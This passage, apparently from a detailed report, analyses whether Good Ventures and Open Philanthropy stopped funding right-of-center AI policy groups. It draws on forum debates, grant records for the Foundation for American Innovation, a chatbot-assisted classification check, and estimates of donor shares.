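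Habryka had thus attributed to Robinson a much milder claim than Habryka's own. Eleven days later, Muehlhauser confirmed a limit that was closer to this milder claim than to Habryka's original sentence or to what a reader would naturally take "This is false" to mean. Robinson was right to reject the sentence he quoted, but his denial would have misled a reader who took it to mean that Good Ventures had no reluctance at all.

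Robinson did not elaborate on the denial in the thread. In February 2026 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, complained that six people had marked it as "helpful" when it offered only an authority figure's reassurance. Austin, one of the six, said he had wanted to thank Robinson for engaging at all, but still wished that Robinson or someone else would say more.

### The podcast

Habryka made his case at greater length in the podcast that Aceso Under Glass published on April 28, 2025. The hosts, Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton, said his main claim was that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, Habryka said, a good project's risk to the donor's reputation had to be obviously low, not just low, because Open Philanthropy's employees did not have enough communication with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

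This would have been especially hard on conservative groups. A program officer might know that a particular Republican think tank was careful and respected, but if she couldn't explain this to Moskovitz, she would have to treat it like any other. Habryka also places the change before the June 2024 announcement, so the limit on right-of-center work could be older than the public cuts. But he was describing a general shift, and this limit may have developed separately.

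The hosts called their reliance on Habryka's word "a big caveat" and the episode "pretty one sided", and said he was also unhappy that it was one-sided. Open Philanthropy's written response gave listeners some of its side, but nobody from the organization was on the show, so the hosts could not question its staff about Habryka's claims. The hosts offered to record another episode with anyone who wanted to argue against him.

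The list of links under the episode overstated Muehlhauser's comment by describing it as being about Good Ventures "not funding right of center work" and leaving out his words "some kinds". A listener who read only the list would have thought Muehlhauser had confirmed Habryka's original claim, when he had explicitly rejected it.

In the comments on the Aceso Under Glass episode, one LessWrong reader took Habryka to be saying that Open Philanthropy would do a fine job, including on right-wing policy, if Good Ventures did not constrain it. Habryka replied that he did not believe this. He thought the constraints were big, but even allowing for them he judged Open Philanthropy's overall effect to be bad, though with much less confidence. He would have had more faith in it under its former leader, Holden Karnofsky. On this view, Open Philanthropy might have turned down a conservative group out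 of poor judgment even if Moskovitz had been willing to fund it.

In a later copy of the Aceso Under Glass discussion, another reader called the interview a "self-indulgent whinge" and said that it could itself explain why the two organizations did not want to fund Lightcone.

### Which groups lost their funding?

On November 4, Toby Tremlett asked organizations on the forum whether they had lost money in the June 2024 cuts and whether anyone had replaced it. Groups that worked on insects, shrimp and wild animals gave detailed answers in his thread.

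Kieran Greig wrote that Good Ventures had supported much of the work of Rethink Priorities, a research organization, over the previous 18 months, and was now ending its funding for work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. The Navigation Fund, another donor, had promised to keep the organization's insect welfare work going through 2026, but Rethink Priorities' other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. Aaron Boddy of the Shrimp Welfare Project said that Open Philanthropy provided 80–90% of his group's money. That grant ran to the end of 2025, and The Navigation Fund planned to cover 2026. Bob Fischer said that some scientists studying insect sentience had lost funding, and that a new foundation, Arthropoda, had not yet replaced all of it.

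Some answers were about work unrelated to animals. Jamie Harris said his organization, Leaf, was short of money partly because Open Philanthropy had stopped funding community-building for high-school students. Austin mentioned Lightcone and said Manifold and two related projects had never received Open Philanthropy money. He suspected that the speakers chosen for their conference had made them look like a reputational risk.

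No right-leaning policy group answered, and Habryka didn't name one when people asked him elsewhere. On LessWrong, he had included "anything that is politically right-leaning" in a list of areas that Good Ventures had left, along with digital minds, invertebrates and wild animals, the rationality community, and human genetic engineering. Grantees' accounts confirm that he was right about the animal work, and Berger had already publicly named digital minds. This makes the entry on the political right more credible, but it doesn't show that the foundation had been funding such work and stopped. One surprised reader asked for examples of right-leaning work that had lost its funding but received none.

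Habryka did answer a similar question in another LessWrong thread. He said he didn't know of any public examples and was uncomfortable sharing details about organizations he had heard about privately. He offered to look for more if enough people were interested, but didn't promise that he could share what he found. On November 28, Mathers asked him in Tremlett's thread exactly which right-coded work he wanted Open Philanthropy to fund, and got no reply there.

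Habryka's most specific comment about right-of-center AI policy projects was about one or two that had found funding. He told Muehlhauser that Open Philanthropy had been involved but, in his view, slightly unhelpful. Muehlhauser guessed that his team had thought the projects were weak even though it counted being right-of-center in their favor. He wasn't sure, because Habryka hadn't named the projects.

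Benjamin Todd came closest to naming a dropped group when he gave the Foundation for American Innovation as an example in a category of his own, but that example does not show that a grant to the group ended.

The lack of names is evidence that Good Ventures didn't cut off many conservative grantees, since somebody would probably have mentioned at least one. It is weaker evidence that Good Ventures didn't cut off a few. The animal groups had good reason to speak up on a forum where many possible replacement donors cared about insects and shrimp. A conservative think tank might never have seen Tremlett's question, and might not have wanted Republican offices to know that it had taken a Democratic donor's money. It might also have hoped that Open Philanthropy would recommend it to another donor.

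## What the grant records show

The grant records show that Good Ventures stopped funding at least one right-leaning AI policy group. Nobody in Tremlett's thread had named one. In July 2024, a month after announcing the cuts, the foundation gave $423,500 to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), the think tank Todd had used as an example, for policy research and advocacy on AI safety. Good Ventures' page on the grant, *Foundation for American Innovation*, calls it an "exit grant", a last payment that gives a group some time to find other money.

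FAI had received one earlier grant, $552,500 from Good Ventures in June 2023 for the same purpose, bringing the total to $976,000. Longterm Wiki, a site that copies data from funders' records, lists no other grants to FAI from Open Philanthropy under either of its names.

### Why did FAI get an exit grant?

Neither page gives a reason, and politics is only one possibility. Open Philanthropy has also used the "exit grant" label for groups that are not on the right. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, got an exit grant of about $1.9 million in October 2023, eight months before the cuts, according to its Longterm Wiki page. Staff might also have decided that FAI's work was not good enough to justify another grant.

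But the limit on right-of-center advocacy is the most likely explanation for FAI losing its funding that summer, though the evidence doesn't prove it. The exit came a month after Good Ventures said it had warned the grantees it was dropping. That December, Todd, who knew the field's funding well, listed FAI among the groups the foundation had recently stopped supporting. Muehlhauser had by then confirmed that a limit existed.

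Good Ventures funded FAI, a right-of-center group, for AI policy advocacy in June 2023 and was ending its support by July 2024. If the limit explains that exit, Good Ventures probably adopted the limit, or began applying it to FAI, between those dates. This fits Habryka's claim that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation in mid-2023 or early 2024.

The grants also suggest that the limit covered more than lobbying. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is a research and education charity that leaves legislative advocacy to a separate sister organization, FAI Action. Good Ventures had been funding the charity's research and advocacy, and it ended support for both.

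FAI also lets its staff disagree with each other in public and generally takes no positions as an institution. Moskovitz said he felt responsible for whatever his grantees do later, so he might find such a group hard to back even if he liked its work on AI. This is speculation, since he did not discuss FAI in the forum thread.

The sums were small. The 2023 grant was about 0.1% of what Good Ventures paid out that year on Open Philanthropy's recommendations, so the foundation could drop FAI and several groups like it and stay well below its 5% ceiling. By comparison, Open Philanthropy recommended $3 million over two years for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI advocacy nonprofit.

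### Habryka's chatbot check

Habryka reported in Tremlett's thread that in November 2024 he gave GPT-o1-preview, an OpenAI model, a spreadsheet of Open Philanthropy's grants since January 2024 and asked whether any of the money had gone to an American think tank or other political organization that could fairly be called "right of center". The model found none. He then asked it to confirm that there was no counterexample to his claim that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund nothing even slightly right of center, and it answered that the claim appeared to hold. He didn't mention FAI during this search.

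The FAI exit grant was a 2024 grant to a right-of-center American group for policy work. The model may have missed it, but more likely the spreadsheet did not yet include it, because the funders publish their grants late. In November 2025, the newest awards in Good Ventures' *Grants Database* were from June of that year. If the delay was similar a year earlier, Habryka's spreadsheet would have ended in about June 2024, just before the FAI grant.

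Austin had asked for examples of right-of-center policy work that Open Philanthropy had funded. The missing grant would not have helped his opponents much, because the best recent American example was a group that Good Ventures was ending its funding for.

Jeff Kaufman, another forum user, thought the model's answer might only mean that the grants didn't look political. He suggested asking the same question about the left. Habryka did so in the same chat, and the model listed 11 of 151 grants, worth $6,370,975, or 3.9% of the total of about $161.9 million.

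The small apparent tilt to the left, 11 grants to none, compares answers to two different questions. Habryka asked about political *organizations* in the United States for the right, but about the fraction of grants that was left-of-center *policy work* for the left, though he told the model to apply the same standard. The model then accepted grants because their goals "aligned" with progressive ideas, which is a much easier test to pass. For example, it counted two housing groups on the left for wanting more homes built, when it could as easily have counted them on the right for wanting fewer restrictions on property owners.

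The model also broke its own rule. It had stated that it would count only American organizations doing policy work in the United States, but six of the 11 grants were for aid, health or economic policy in other countries:

- two grants to the Clinton Health Access Initiative for work on global health aid ($993,775 together)
- a grant to Albright Stonebridge Group, a consulting firm, for aid advocacy in South Korea ($1 million)
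- a grant to the Peterson Institute for International Economics for work on economic reform in India ($680,000)
- two grants to Government Relations Group, for a study tour in Ghana and for Japanese support for eliminating neglected tropical diseases ($290,200 together).

Two others were for international animal and food projects. One supported a global benchmark on farmed animals and the other paid for work in several countries against laws restricting the labels on plant-based food. The share falls as these grants come out:

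| Grants still counted as left-of-center | Number | Amount | Share of all money |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's full list | 11 | $6.37 million | 3.9% |
| Without the six on aid, health or economic policy abroad | 5 | $3.41 million | 2.1% |
| Also without the two international animal and food projects | 3 | $2.80 million | 1.7% |
| Also without the two housing grants | 1 | $2.50 million | 1.5% |

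The last step follows Kaufman's argument that the housing movement was not very left or right. The one remaining grant went to the Plant Based Foods Association for advocacy and work with companies. Kaufman also objected to labeling this kind of work left-wing. He expected people who work on animal welfare and global health to be fairly left-wing on average, but said the test was not meant to measure that. If he is right, the count for the left is also zero.

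He knew little about the Clinton and Albright organizations, but he thought the left-of-center label was a reasonable guess because politicians on the left had founded them. He wrote that if Open Philanthropy had funded similar international organizations founded by Republicans, people would count those grants for the right. So the 1.7% figure is the better answer to Habryka's question about American policy, but it may understate how many grantees had links to Democrats.

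None of the 11 grants concerned AI, so the check provides almost no evidence about whether Open Philanthropy's AI policy funding leaned one way. Habryka acknowledged this, writing that the answer "doesn't seem great" and that some of the AI grants leaned left in ways he thought the model could detect. He had to leave, but he invited others to repeat the exercise. He had also warned that less than a year had passed since the funding shift, so there might be few counterexamples even if his claim was wrong.

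### Older grants to the right

Another participant in the discussion remembered that Open Philanthropy had funded right-leaning American groups in other fields. The Niskanen Center, a think tank that grew out of the libertarian movement, had received three grants for work on immigration. The American Conservative Union Foundation, whose parent organization hosts the Conservative Political Action Conference (CPAC), had received money for criminal justice reform. The records confirm both:

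| Date | Recipient | Amount | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Niskanen Center | $360,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2016 | American Conservative Union Foundation | $200,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| July 2017 | American Conservative Union Foundation | $206,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2018 | Niskanen Center | $400,000 | Good Ventures |
| August 2018 | American Conservative Union Foundation | $212,000 | Good Ventures |
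| October 2019 | American Conservative Union Foundation | $225,000 | Good Ventures |
| January 2020 | Niskanen Center | $200,000 | Good Ventures |
| 2021 | American Conservative Union Foundation | $150,000 | Good Ventures |

Niskanen is the weaker counterexample. Libertarians often side with the left on immigration, and the center wanted fewer barriers to it. GiveWell's *Niskanen Immigration Policy Grant* attributes the first award to the center's "unusual level of alignment with us on this issue". A Democratic donor would have had little trouble defending that grant to his friends. The 2020 payment was an exit grant that supported the center's immigration team for one more year.

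The American Conservative Union grants are harder to reconcile with a general dislike of the right. They funded a program run by Pat Nolan, later called the Nolan Center for Justice, which sought support for criminal justice reform among conservative lawmakers and the wider conservative base. Good Ventures kept funding it throughout Donald Trump's first term.

Coefficient Giving still cites this work to show that it has funded groups on both the left and the right. When Fox News criticized the organization in 2026 for past grants to progressive groups, a spokesperson pointed to Nolan's program and noted that Trump had signed a major reform, the First Step Act, while Open Philanthropy was funding this work. Fox put the total for the American Conservative Union at $612,000, but the five grants add up to $993,000. Even the higher figure is less than 1% of the roughly $130 million that Fox reported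 for the whole criminal justice program, most of which went to progressive groups.

These grants show that Moskovitz and Tuna were once willing to associate their foundation publicly with a conservative one. Habryka was writing about what Open Philanthropy would fund in late 2024, so the grants do not refute him. The last grant to the Nolan Center came in 2021, the year Open Philanthropy handed its criminal justice work to a separate organization, Just Impact. If Habryka is right about when Moskovitz's attitude changed, all eight grants came before the change.

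Open Philanthropy called Civita, the Norwegian think tank that Nadeau had suggested, "a right-of-center think tank" when it recommended about $155,000 for work on foreign aid in September 2023. It renewed the grant in 2025 with about $240,000, so the June 2024 cuts did not end support for every right-of-center organization worldwide.

But Civita plays no part in American politics, as Habryka pointed out, so the grant it received can't settle an argument about them. The grant also concerned foreign aid, whereas the limit Muehlhauser described applied to AI policy.

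### AI policy grants before and after the cuts

The two FAI grants are the only known Good Ventures grants from 2022 to 2026 for AI policy work by a right-of-center American group. The first came before the June 2024 announcement, and the second, the exit grant, came just after it.

No new right-of-center grantee is known from the rest of the period before the limit loosened in October 2025, although the foundation kept funding AI work. Good Ventures' list of grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" includes ten awards from July to October 2024, totaling about $11 million. Most went to universities and other researchers, and the largest, $5.1 million, went to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

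There was more policy work among the 25 newest AI grants that Open Philanthropy listed at one point in 2025. They included:

- $5.4 million for an AI governance program at the University of Oxford
- about $3.4 million in two grants to the Centre for the Governance of AI
- $2.3 million for Global Shield, which advocates policies on global catastrophic risks
- $1.6 million for SeedAI, an American nonprofit
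- about $240,000 for an Institute for Security and Technology project on export controls for AI chips.

None of these 25 grants went to a recognizably right-of-center policy group. In June 2025 Good Ventures also awarded $8.3 million to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for a program on AI security and stability. That grant was more than eight times the total FAI had received.

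These lists cover only part of the period, and the grants they leave out could include one to a conservative group. Even with complete lists, the comparison would be weak. Good Ventures had made one such grant in the two years before the cuts, so a year or so without another is not very surprising. The exit grant is better evidence than the gap after it because it records a decision to leave.

The period since October 2025 is even harder to judge. Good Ventures became willing to consider a wider range of right-of-center proposals around then, but the grants it had published by November only ran through June. No later AI policy grant to a right-of-center group is known. The clearest sign of a real change would be a new grant to FAI, because Good Ventures would be returning to a group it had stopped funding.

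### What the records leave out

The database doesn't list applications that were refused or never made, so it can't show how many groups the limit affected. It can show a loss only when a group already had a grant, as FAI did.

The database probably also omits grants that other donors made on Open Philanthropy's advice. FAI, for example, might have received one a month after its exit grant. Habryka mentioned one or two right-of-center AI policy projects that found funding with some involvement from Open Philanthropy. If other donors paid for them, those projects would be missing too.

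Open Philanthropy's grant database can omit grants made through pooled funds, even when Good Ventures contributes to those funds. Good Ventures gave $20 million over four years to the Lead Exposure Action Fund, which pays for work against lead poisoning, and other donors added more than $80 million. Open Philanthropy managed the fund but treated it as a grantee, so the database listed the payment to the fund, while the fund's own grants were listed on a separate website. If Good Ventures had supported conservative AI groups through a similar fund, searching the database for those groups would not have shown that support.

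The records also classify grants by subject, not politics. SeedAI received $1.6 million for general support, which it could have spent on briefing Republicans, Democrats or both. A count of only right-of-center organizations will miss any conservative-facing work by other grantees, and Muehlhauser had said that Good Ventures funded plenty of it.

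## Whether money or good projects were scarce

Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, argued in November 2024 that the limit on right-of-center advocacy mattered little. He wrote that his team had looked for right-of-center policy projects for years and that "millions (maybe tens of millions)" of dollars were available for them. But he said the team had found only a few that it expected to reduce catastrophic risks from AI enough to meet its standard. He thought anyone who wanted to start or expand such a group should apply.

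If Muehlhauser was right about the money, other donors could easily have replaced what Good Ventures is known to have withdrawn. The foundation's two grants to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) came to $976,000, and even $5 million would have been more than five times that. But his range is very wide, and he didn't say whether he meant money per year or in total, or how firmly anyone had promised it.

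*Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP*, the call for proposals that Muehlhauser recommended to applicants, asked for short expressions of interest in six subject areas. It said that Good Ventures or any of more than 20 other philanthropists might fund the strong ones.

### Could other donors fill the gap?

Habryka replied by citing Muehlhauser's own statement that the other donors declined most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations. He argued that if Good Ventures wouldn't fund a group and the remaining donors usually said no, the group's prospects were much worse than before. He guessed that most of the proposals Open Philanthropy liked but could not send to Good Ventures never found funding, but he admitted that he didn't know, and said a success rate of 60% would not surprise him much.

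Donors can decline most recommendations while most projects still get funded. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Open Philanthropy shows a project to five donors and each has an independent 20% chance of funding it. Each donor declines four projects in five, but the project has a 67% chance of at least one yes. With only two interested donors, the chance falls to 36%. A right-of-center AI group's chance of funding therefore depends heavily on how many of the 20-odd donors would consider it at all. Muehlhauser said only that his team recommended such work to "several".

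He also said that his team had "consistently been able to help such work find funding". Even if that is true of every project the team took up, it may reveal little about the projects it didn't. Habryka pointed out in a footnote that Open Philanthropy considers whether a donor is likely to exist before it decides to evaluate a proposal. An idea that seems unlikely to attract a donor may therefore never become a recommendation, in which case it isn't counted as a failure to find funding.

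Todd's estimates suggest that money was scarcer than Muehlhauser had indicated. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Todd among the advisers on that year's grants from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Todd guessed that many groups in the areas Good Ventures had left, or wasn't fully funding, could reach only about 25% of the philanthropic money for AI safety. He estimated that they faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the Tallinn round. A project 20% better than the weakest one Good Ventures would fund could therefore have gone unfunded.

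But Todd was averaging over a mix of groups, including the rationality community, think tanks outside the United States, and Republican-leaning ones. Right-of-center groups may have done better than the rest if Muehlhauser's donors were specifically looking for them.

Habryka's other main objection was that Open Philanthropy did not know most of the people who could do good work of this kind. He blamed this partly on earlier choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Muehlhauser replied that Habryka should point those people to the call for proposals. That would help a conservative policy expert with a plan and a budget, but not one who had never thought of starting an AI group or who assumed from what she had heard that nobody would fund it.

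Some evidence supports Habryka. Muehlhauser himself had written that most people in the field had more contacts on the left. Todd added that Open Philanthropy was short of staff and could easily miss small, new organizations that needed less than $250,000, as many conservative start-ups would at first.

Habryka also distrusted the funding standard, arguing that Open Philanthropy had to stay "in-sync" with Good Ventures. He expected Open Philanthropy's estimates of a project's value to be least reliable where Good Ventures had strong opinions related to its own reputation. If he was right, some right-of-center projects may have fallen below the bar because of Good Ventures' preferences. He gave no example, and Muehlhauser said that being right-of-center counted in a project's favor.

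### Did Good Ventures supply 95% of the money?

Habryka also estimated that Good Ventures supplied, and would probably keep supplying, at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. When Muehlhauser denied this, Habryka offered to bet that the share for 2024 would be above 90%, and to let a trusted third party settle the bet. His best guess was still 95%, but he wanted some margin. He would count only the money that Open Philanthropy had caused donors to give.

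Muehlhauser said he would rather not spend more time on the argument, but he linked to an example, the pooled fund against lead poisoning. Habryka worked through it:

1. Good Ventures had put in about 20% of the fund, which left roughly $20 million a year from other donors for four years.
2. Open Philanthropy deserved about half the credit for that money, or $10 million a year.
3. Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendations.

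By these figures, the lead fund makes up 1.6% of the total. Habryka concluded that Open Philanthropy would need about three projects of this size every year to bring Good Ventures' share below 95%, and he didn't think they existed. Even with full credit for the lead fund, the other donors' share would be only 3.2%.

The calculation is correct, but it leaves out other grants made on Open Philanthropy's advice, such as the tens of millions of dollars that Muehlhauser had mentioned for work on global catastrophic risks.

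Berger's figure of about 15% for other donors in 2024 comes to about $106 million if Good Ventures gave $600 million. These donors gave the lead fund about $84 million for its four years. Counting all of that in 2024 leaves about $22 million for everything else, which fits Berger's statement that individually recommended grants came to tens of millions. The split is rough, because a small change in his rounded 15% would move it by several million dollars. But it shows how far the answer depends on the method of counting:

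| What counts as other donors' money | Amount in 2024 | Good Ventures' share |
|---|---|---|
| All four years of the lead fund, plus other grants | $106 million | 85% |
| One year of the lead fund, plus other grants | $43 million | 93% |
| Half of one year of the lead fund, plus other grants | $32.5 million | 95% |
| Half of one year of the lead fund, plus half of other grants | $21.5 million | 97% |

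Habryka's estimate was therefore about right by his own definition. Muehlhauser's denial was right if he meant all the money that passed through Open Philanthropy or followed its advice, including money the donors would have given anyway. Habryka's expectation that the share would stay at 95% was less accurate. Coefficient Giving more than doubled the money it directed from other donors in 2025, which brought Good Ventures' share down to about 80%, though some of the increase may again be multi-year commitments.

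None of these figures is for AI policy, where even Habryka thought the foundation's share could be much lower. A right-of-center founder would have needed a figure for that field, because donors who give to fight lead poisoning may not be interested in AI.

Even so, the 95% estimate is a useful check on Muehlhauser's claim about available money. If the estimate was right, other donors were giving about $32 million a year to all causes because of Open Philanthropy. Tens of millions for right-of-center AI policy alone would have taken most of that. So at the upper end of his range, Muehlhauser must have meant money that donors were willing to give if good projects appeared, and nobody can check that willingness until somebody asks for the money.

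### How a funding limit can cause a shortage of projects

Muehlhauser took the small number of good projects as evidence that the limit did little harm. But people decide which projects to start partly based on who might fund them.

Suppose a former Republican Senate aide wants to start an AI policy group, either bipartisan or openly right-of-center. The numbers in this example are invented. She thinks that without any limit, Good Ventures would be 60% likely to fund whichever version she chose, and that if it refused, she would have a 20% chance of getting the money from other donors. She expects the right-of-center group to do 25% more good, because conservative offices would trust it more. She has heard about the limit but can't find out whether it covers her plan, so she assumes a 50% chance that it does.

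| Her options | Chance of funding | Good done if funded | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan group | 68% | 100 | 68 |
| Right-of-center group with no limit | 68% | 125 | 85 |
| Right-of-center group if the limit may apply | 44% | 125 | 55 |
| Right-of-center group if the limit certainly applies | 20% | 125 | 25 |

Without the limit, she would start the right-of-center group, but the possibility of a refusal alone makes the bipartisan group the better choice. Open Philanthropy then never receives a right-of-center proposal from her, and the other donors keep the money they would have spent on it. If several founders reason this way, Muehlhauser's team can truthfully report that it has more money than good projects, even though the limit caused the shortage of projects.

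Despite her doubts about Good Ventures, she would start a right-of-center group if she thought the other donors had a better than 35% chance of funding one. So Muehlhauser's claim that millions were available could have encouraged founders if they had known about it, but he made it in a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, where few Republican staffers were likely to see it.

An existing grantee has more to lose. Suppose a policy group has a budget of $5 million and Good Ventures pays $4 million of it, the 80% share that Todd said was common. Another donor offers the group $200,000 to brief Republican offices. Its managers think the briefings would do as much good as $300,000 of their ordinary work, but they worry that accepting could lose them all of Good Ventures' money for a year. A 7.5% chance of losing $4 million is an expected loss of $300,000, so they would accept if they thought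 the risk was below 7.5% and refuse if they thought it was higher. A real group might refuse at a lower risk, because losing four-fifths of its budget could force it to close.

This group already has a donor for its conservative-facing work but turns the money down. More money for such work would not change its mind unless the program became much more valuable or somebody promised to replace the $4 million.

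It is uncertain whether real managers saw a risk close to 7.5%. Habryka's evidence that a group could lose its funding because of affiliation came from the rationality community, not from policy groups that talked to Republicans. A manager who believed Muehlhauser's assurance that Good Ventures funded plenty of work with Republicans would have accepted the $200,000, but she would have had to trust a forum comment about a limit with unclear boundaries.

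### What would show a real lack of people?

There may have been few conservatives with the knowledge and interest to run a good AI policy group, as Muehlhauser's description of a mostly left-of-center field suggests. His team had also been searching "for years" by November 2024, whereas the limit probably began to affect FAI between June 2023 and July 2024. If good projects were already hard to find before then, the limit did not cause the shortage, though it could have made it worse.

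A lack of people is not always permanent, however. Coefficient Giving wrote in its 2025 letter that AI safety lacked talent when it began funding the field, so it paid for training and early research. In 2019 it made a $250,000 grant to a student side project that became MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. The first group had five fellows, and MATS now runs several groups a year of around 100 each. Coefficient also wrote that many of its best grants required its staff to recruit a founder or, in effect, build the organization first.

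That kind of help takes a lot of staff time for each dollar granted, and investigators had less reason to spend that time on a conservative founder whom Good Ventures might refuse to fund. The limit could therefore have reduced the number of projects even if no founder knew about it.

Coefficient's application records would best distinguish these explanations. If the limit was deterring founders, right-of-center applications should have dropped as word of it spread and risen after Good Ventures loosened it in October 2025. If few suitable people existed, the number should have stayed low throughout. Republicans' return to power in 2025 complicates the comparison, because it gave conservatives another reason to start AI groups. Applications from bipartisan groups over the same period, or right-of-center applications to funders without such a limit, would help separate the effect of the change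 in power from that of the limit.

It would also help to know why past proposals were refused. If reviewers who didn't know the donors' preferences had rated most right-of-center proposals as weak, Muehlhauser would be right about quality. If they had rated many as strong and no donor had funded them, money was scarce. Neither result would account for people who never applied. Someone would have to ask conservatives who started bipartisan groups or took other jobs what they would have done if a funder had been more open to their work. They might not answer frankly, because publicly criticizing Good Ventures could, by Habryka's best guess, hurt a group's chances of funding.

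Public evidence suggests that at least one right-of-center project, Sam Hammond's fellowship program at FAI, had room for more money. Todd called paying for more fellows a reasonable use of funding, though he expected each extra fellow to add less than the last and was not giving a blanket recommendation. This suggests that money had not reached every good project, but one example doesn't disprove Muehlhauser's claim that there were few of them.

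A real shortage of experienced conservatives in AI safety seems likely, and some deterrence also seems likely. Nothing published shows how large either was.

### The argument for publishing the limit

Jason, the forum user who first noticed the gap in Muehlhauser's post, objected to the secrecy rather than the refusal. He called the foundation "the 800-pound gorilla" of the field and argued that people needed to know which kinds of work it would not fund, so that other donors could support that work and founders could look for other money before quitting their jobs.

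Other donors had made similar requests after the June 2024 announcement. In the comments on *An update from Good Ventures*, one person asked whether Open Philanthropy's staff would describe the grants they would have recommended if not for the new policy, because he and other donors might want to fund them. Another asked how a potential donor would learn about any of the dropped subjects besides digital minds.

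Habryka drafted an example of the statement he wanted from Open Philanthropy, which explained that when Good Ventures didn't want to fund something, the decision passed to a loose set of outside donors who had their own particular interests and weaker relationships with Open Philanthropy. He believed most readers of Muehlhauser's original post had concluded that Good Ventures wasn't substantially reluctant to make right-of-center grants. That mistake would leave founders too optimistic about funding and donors unaware that there was a gap to fill.

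Moskovitz gave few details because he expected people to argue over each one. He wrote that the attitude in effective altruist communities was "give an inch, fight a mile", so he would "choose to be less legible instead". Muehlhauser's comments also suggest that the limit's boundaries were unclear and might move, so a published rule could have scared off groups that Good Ventures was willing to fund.

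These are good reasons not to defend each refusal in public, but weaker reasons not to mention the limit at all. Muehlhauser eventually disclosed it in a single sentence, without naming a group or explaining the foundation's motives. Good Ventures could have published a similar sentence in June 2024 and declined to discuss it further. It would probably still have faced questions about where the limit lay, as Muehlhauser did. But silence hurt the funder too. Muehlhauser complained that most guesses he had heard about why his team refused grants were wrong, and people are more likely to guess when nobody tells them the rules.

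Publishing the limit would have been more useful to founders and to donors outside Open Philanthropy's network than to the donors it advised on right-of-center work. The advised donors were already receiving its recommendations, and the others had no such source of information.

Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) listed recommendations from Tallinn's advisers that went beyond the money he was providing, so that other donors could consider them. Todd warned that the list was not very reliable, because the advisers had put less effort into that part of their work. His own post linked to the list and named the areas that Good Ventures had left. Eight days later, Richard Ngo, who had worked at OpenAI, commented that the post had convinced him to sell $200,000 more of his shares in the company than he would have otherwise,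 so that he could donate the money quickly. He didn't say which groups would get it.

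## Who paid for conservative-facing AI safety work

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is the only right-of-center AI policy group known to have lost Good Ventures' funding. It found replacement funding from an existing donor, Jaan Tallinn, whose 2024 grants Todd had helped to choose. Tallinn gave FAI far more after Good Ventures stopped funding it. In 2026 Moskovitz gave to FAI again, through a grant round that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had organized for Tallinn.

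The funding of other groups that work with conservatives is harder to trace. American charities have to publish their income and spending, but they can keep their donors' names private. Private foundations such as Good Ventures must report their grants, but companies and individuals don't have to, so foundation grants are much easier to find than their donations.

### How much FAI lost

FAI began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs and relaunched under its current name in 2023, the year of its first Good Ventures grant. It works on energy, telecommunications and government reform as well as AI. Others describe FAI as right-of-center more readily than it describes itself that way. *FAI's 2023 Annual Report* says the organization looks forward to working with policymakers "of all political stripes". FAI's *About* page lists conservative funders such as the Sarah Scaife Foundation and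 the Searle Freedom Trust, but also the Hewlett and Packard foundations, which are not conservative.

ProPublica's *The Foundation For American Innovation*, which compiles FAI's tax filings, lists revenue of $3.7 million in 2023 and $5.1 million in 2024. Good Ventures' first grant equaled 15% of FAI's 2023 revenue, and the exit grant equaled 8% of its 2024 revenue. The exit grant was roughly what FAI spent that year on pay and benefits for its senior economist and its director of outreach combined. Losing that much would hurt a small think tank, but FAI finished 2024 with a surplus of $1.4 million, more than three times the exit grant.

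FAI's revenue then roughly quadrupled. *FAI's 2025 Growth and Program Breakdown* (2026) gives a preliminary, unaudited figure of around $20 million for 2025. The table compares FAI's revenue with its known awards from Good Ventures, Tallinn and Moskovitz.

| Year | FAI's revenue | Good Ventures | Tallinn | Moskovitz, through SFF | Combined share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $3.7 million | $552,500 | $189,000 | none known | 20% |
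| 2024 | $5.1 million | $423,500 (exit grant) | $518,000 | none known | 18% |
| 2025 | about $20 million | none known | $777,000 | none known | 4% |
| 2026 | no annual figure yet | none known | $254,000 | $785,000 | – |

The percentages are approximate because a group may record a grant in a different year from the one in which it was awarded. Tallinn's 2023 figure covers only the second of that year's two rounds. The amounts for Tallinn and Moskovitz are Survival and Flourishing Fund recommendations. The donor normally pays these, but occasionally a recommended grant is not made.

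Even so, FAI became much less dependent on AI safety donors. They supplied about 20% of its money in 2023 and 4% in 2025, mainly because its other funding grew so quickly.

### Did Tallinn fill the gap?

Tallinn's award to FAI nearly tripled between the second half of 2023 and the second half of 2024, even though the total for his rounds fell from $21.3 million to $19.9 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. FAI's share rose from under 2% to 2.6%.

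Tallinn's main panel of six advisers, which included Todd, accounted for $388,000 of FAI's 2024 award. Tallinn also had two smaller panels, one concerned with fairness and the other with freedom. The freedom panel, whose focus seems the closest fit for a right-of-center group, accounted for only $66,000, and the fairness panel recommended nothing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added $64,000 by averaging the views of all the advisers.

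Todd and his fellow advisers may well have increased FAI's award to make up for the exit, though neither he nor Tallinn has said so publicly. Todd praised FAI that December and also had a hand in Tallinn's grant, so the praise and the grant are not independent judgments.

Tallinn fully replaced the money FAI lost from Good Ventures if 2023 is the baseline, but not if 2024 is. The two donors together awarded FAI $741,500 in 2023 and $941,500 in 2024, and Tallinn alone awarded $777,000 in 2025. His increase from 2024 to 2025 covered about 60% of Good Ventures' exit grant.

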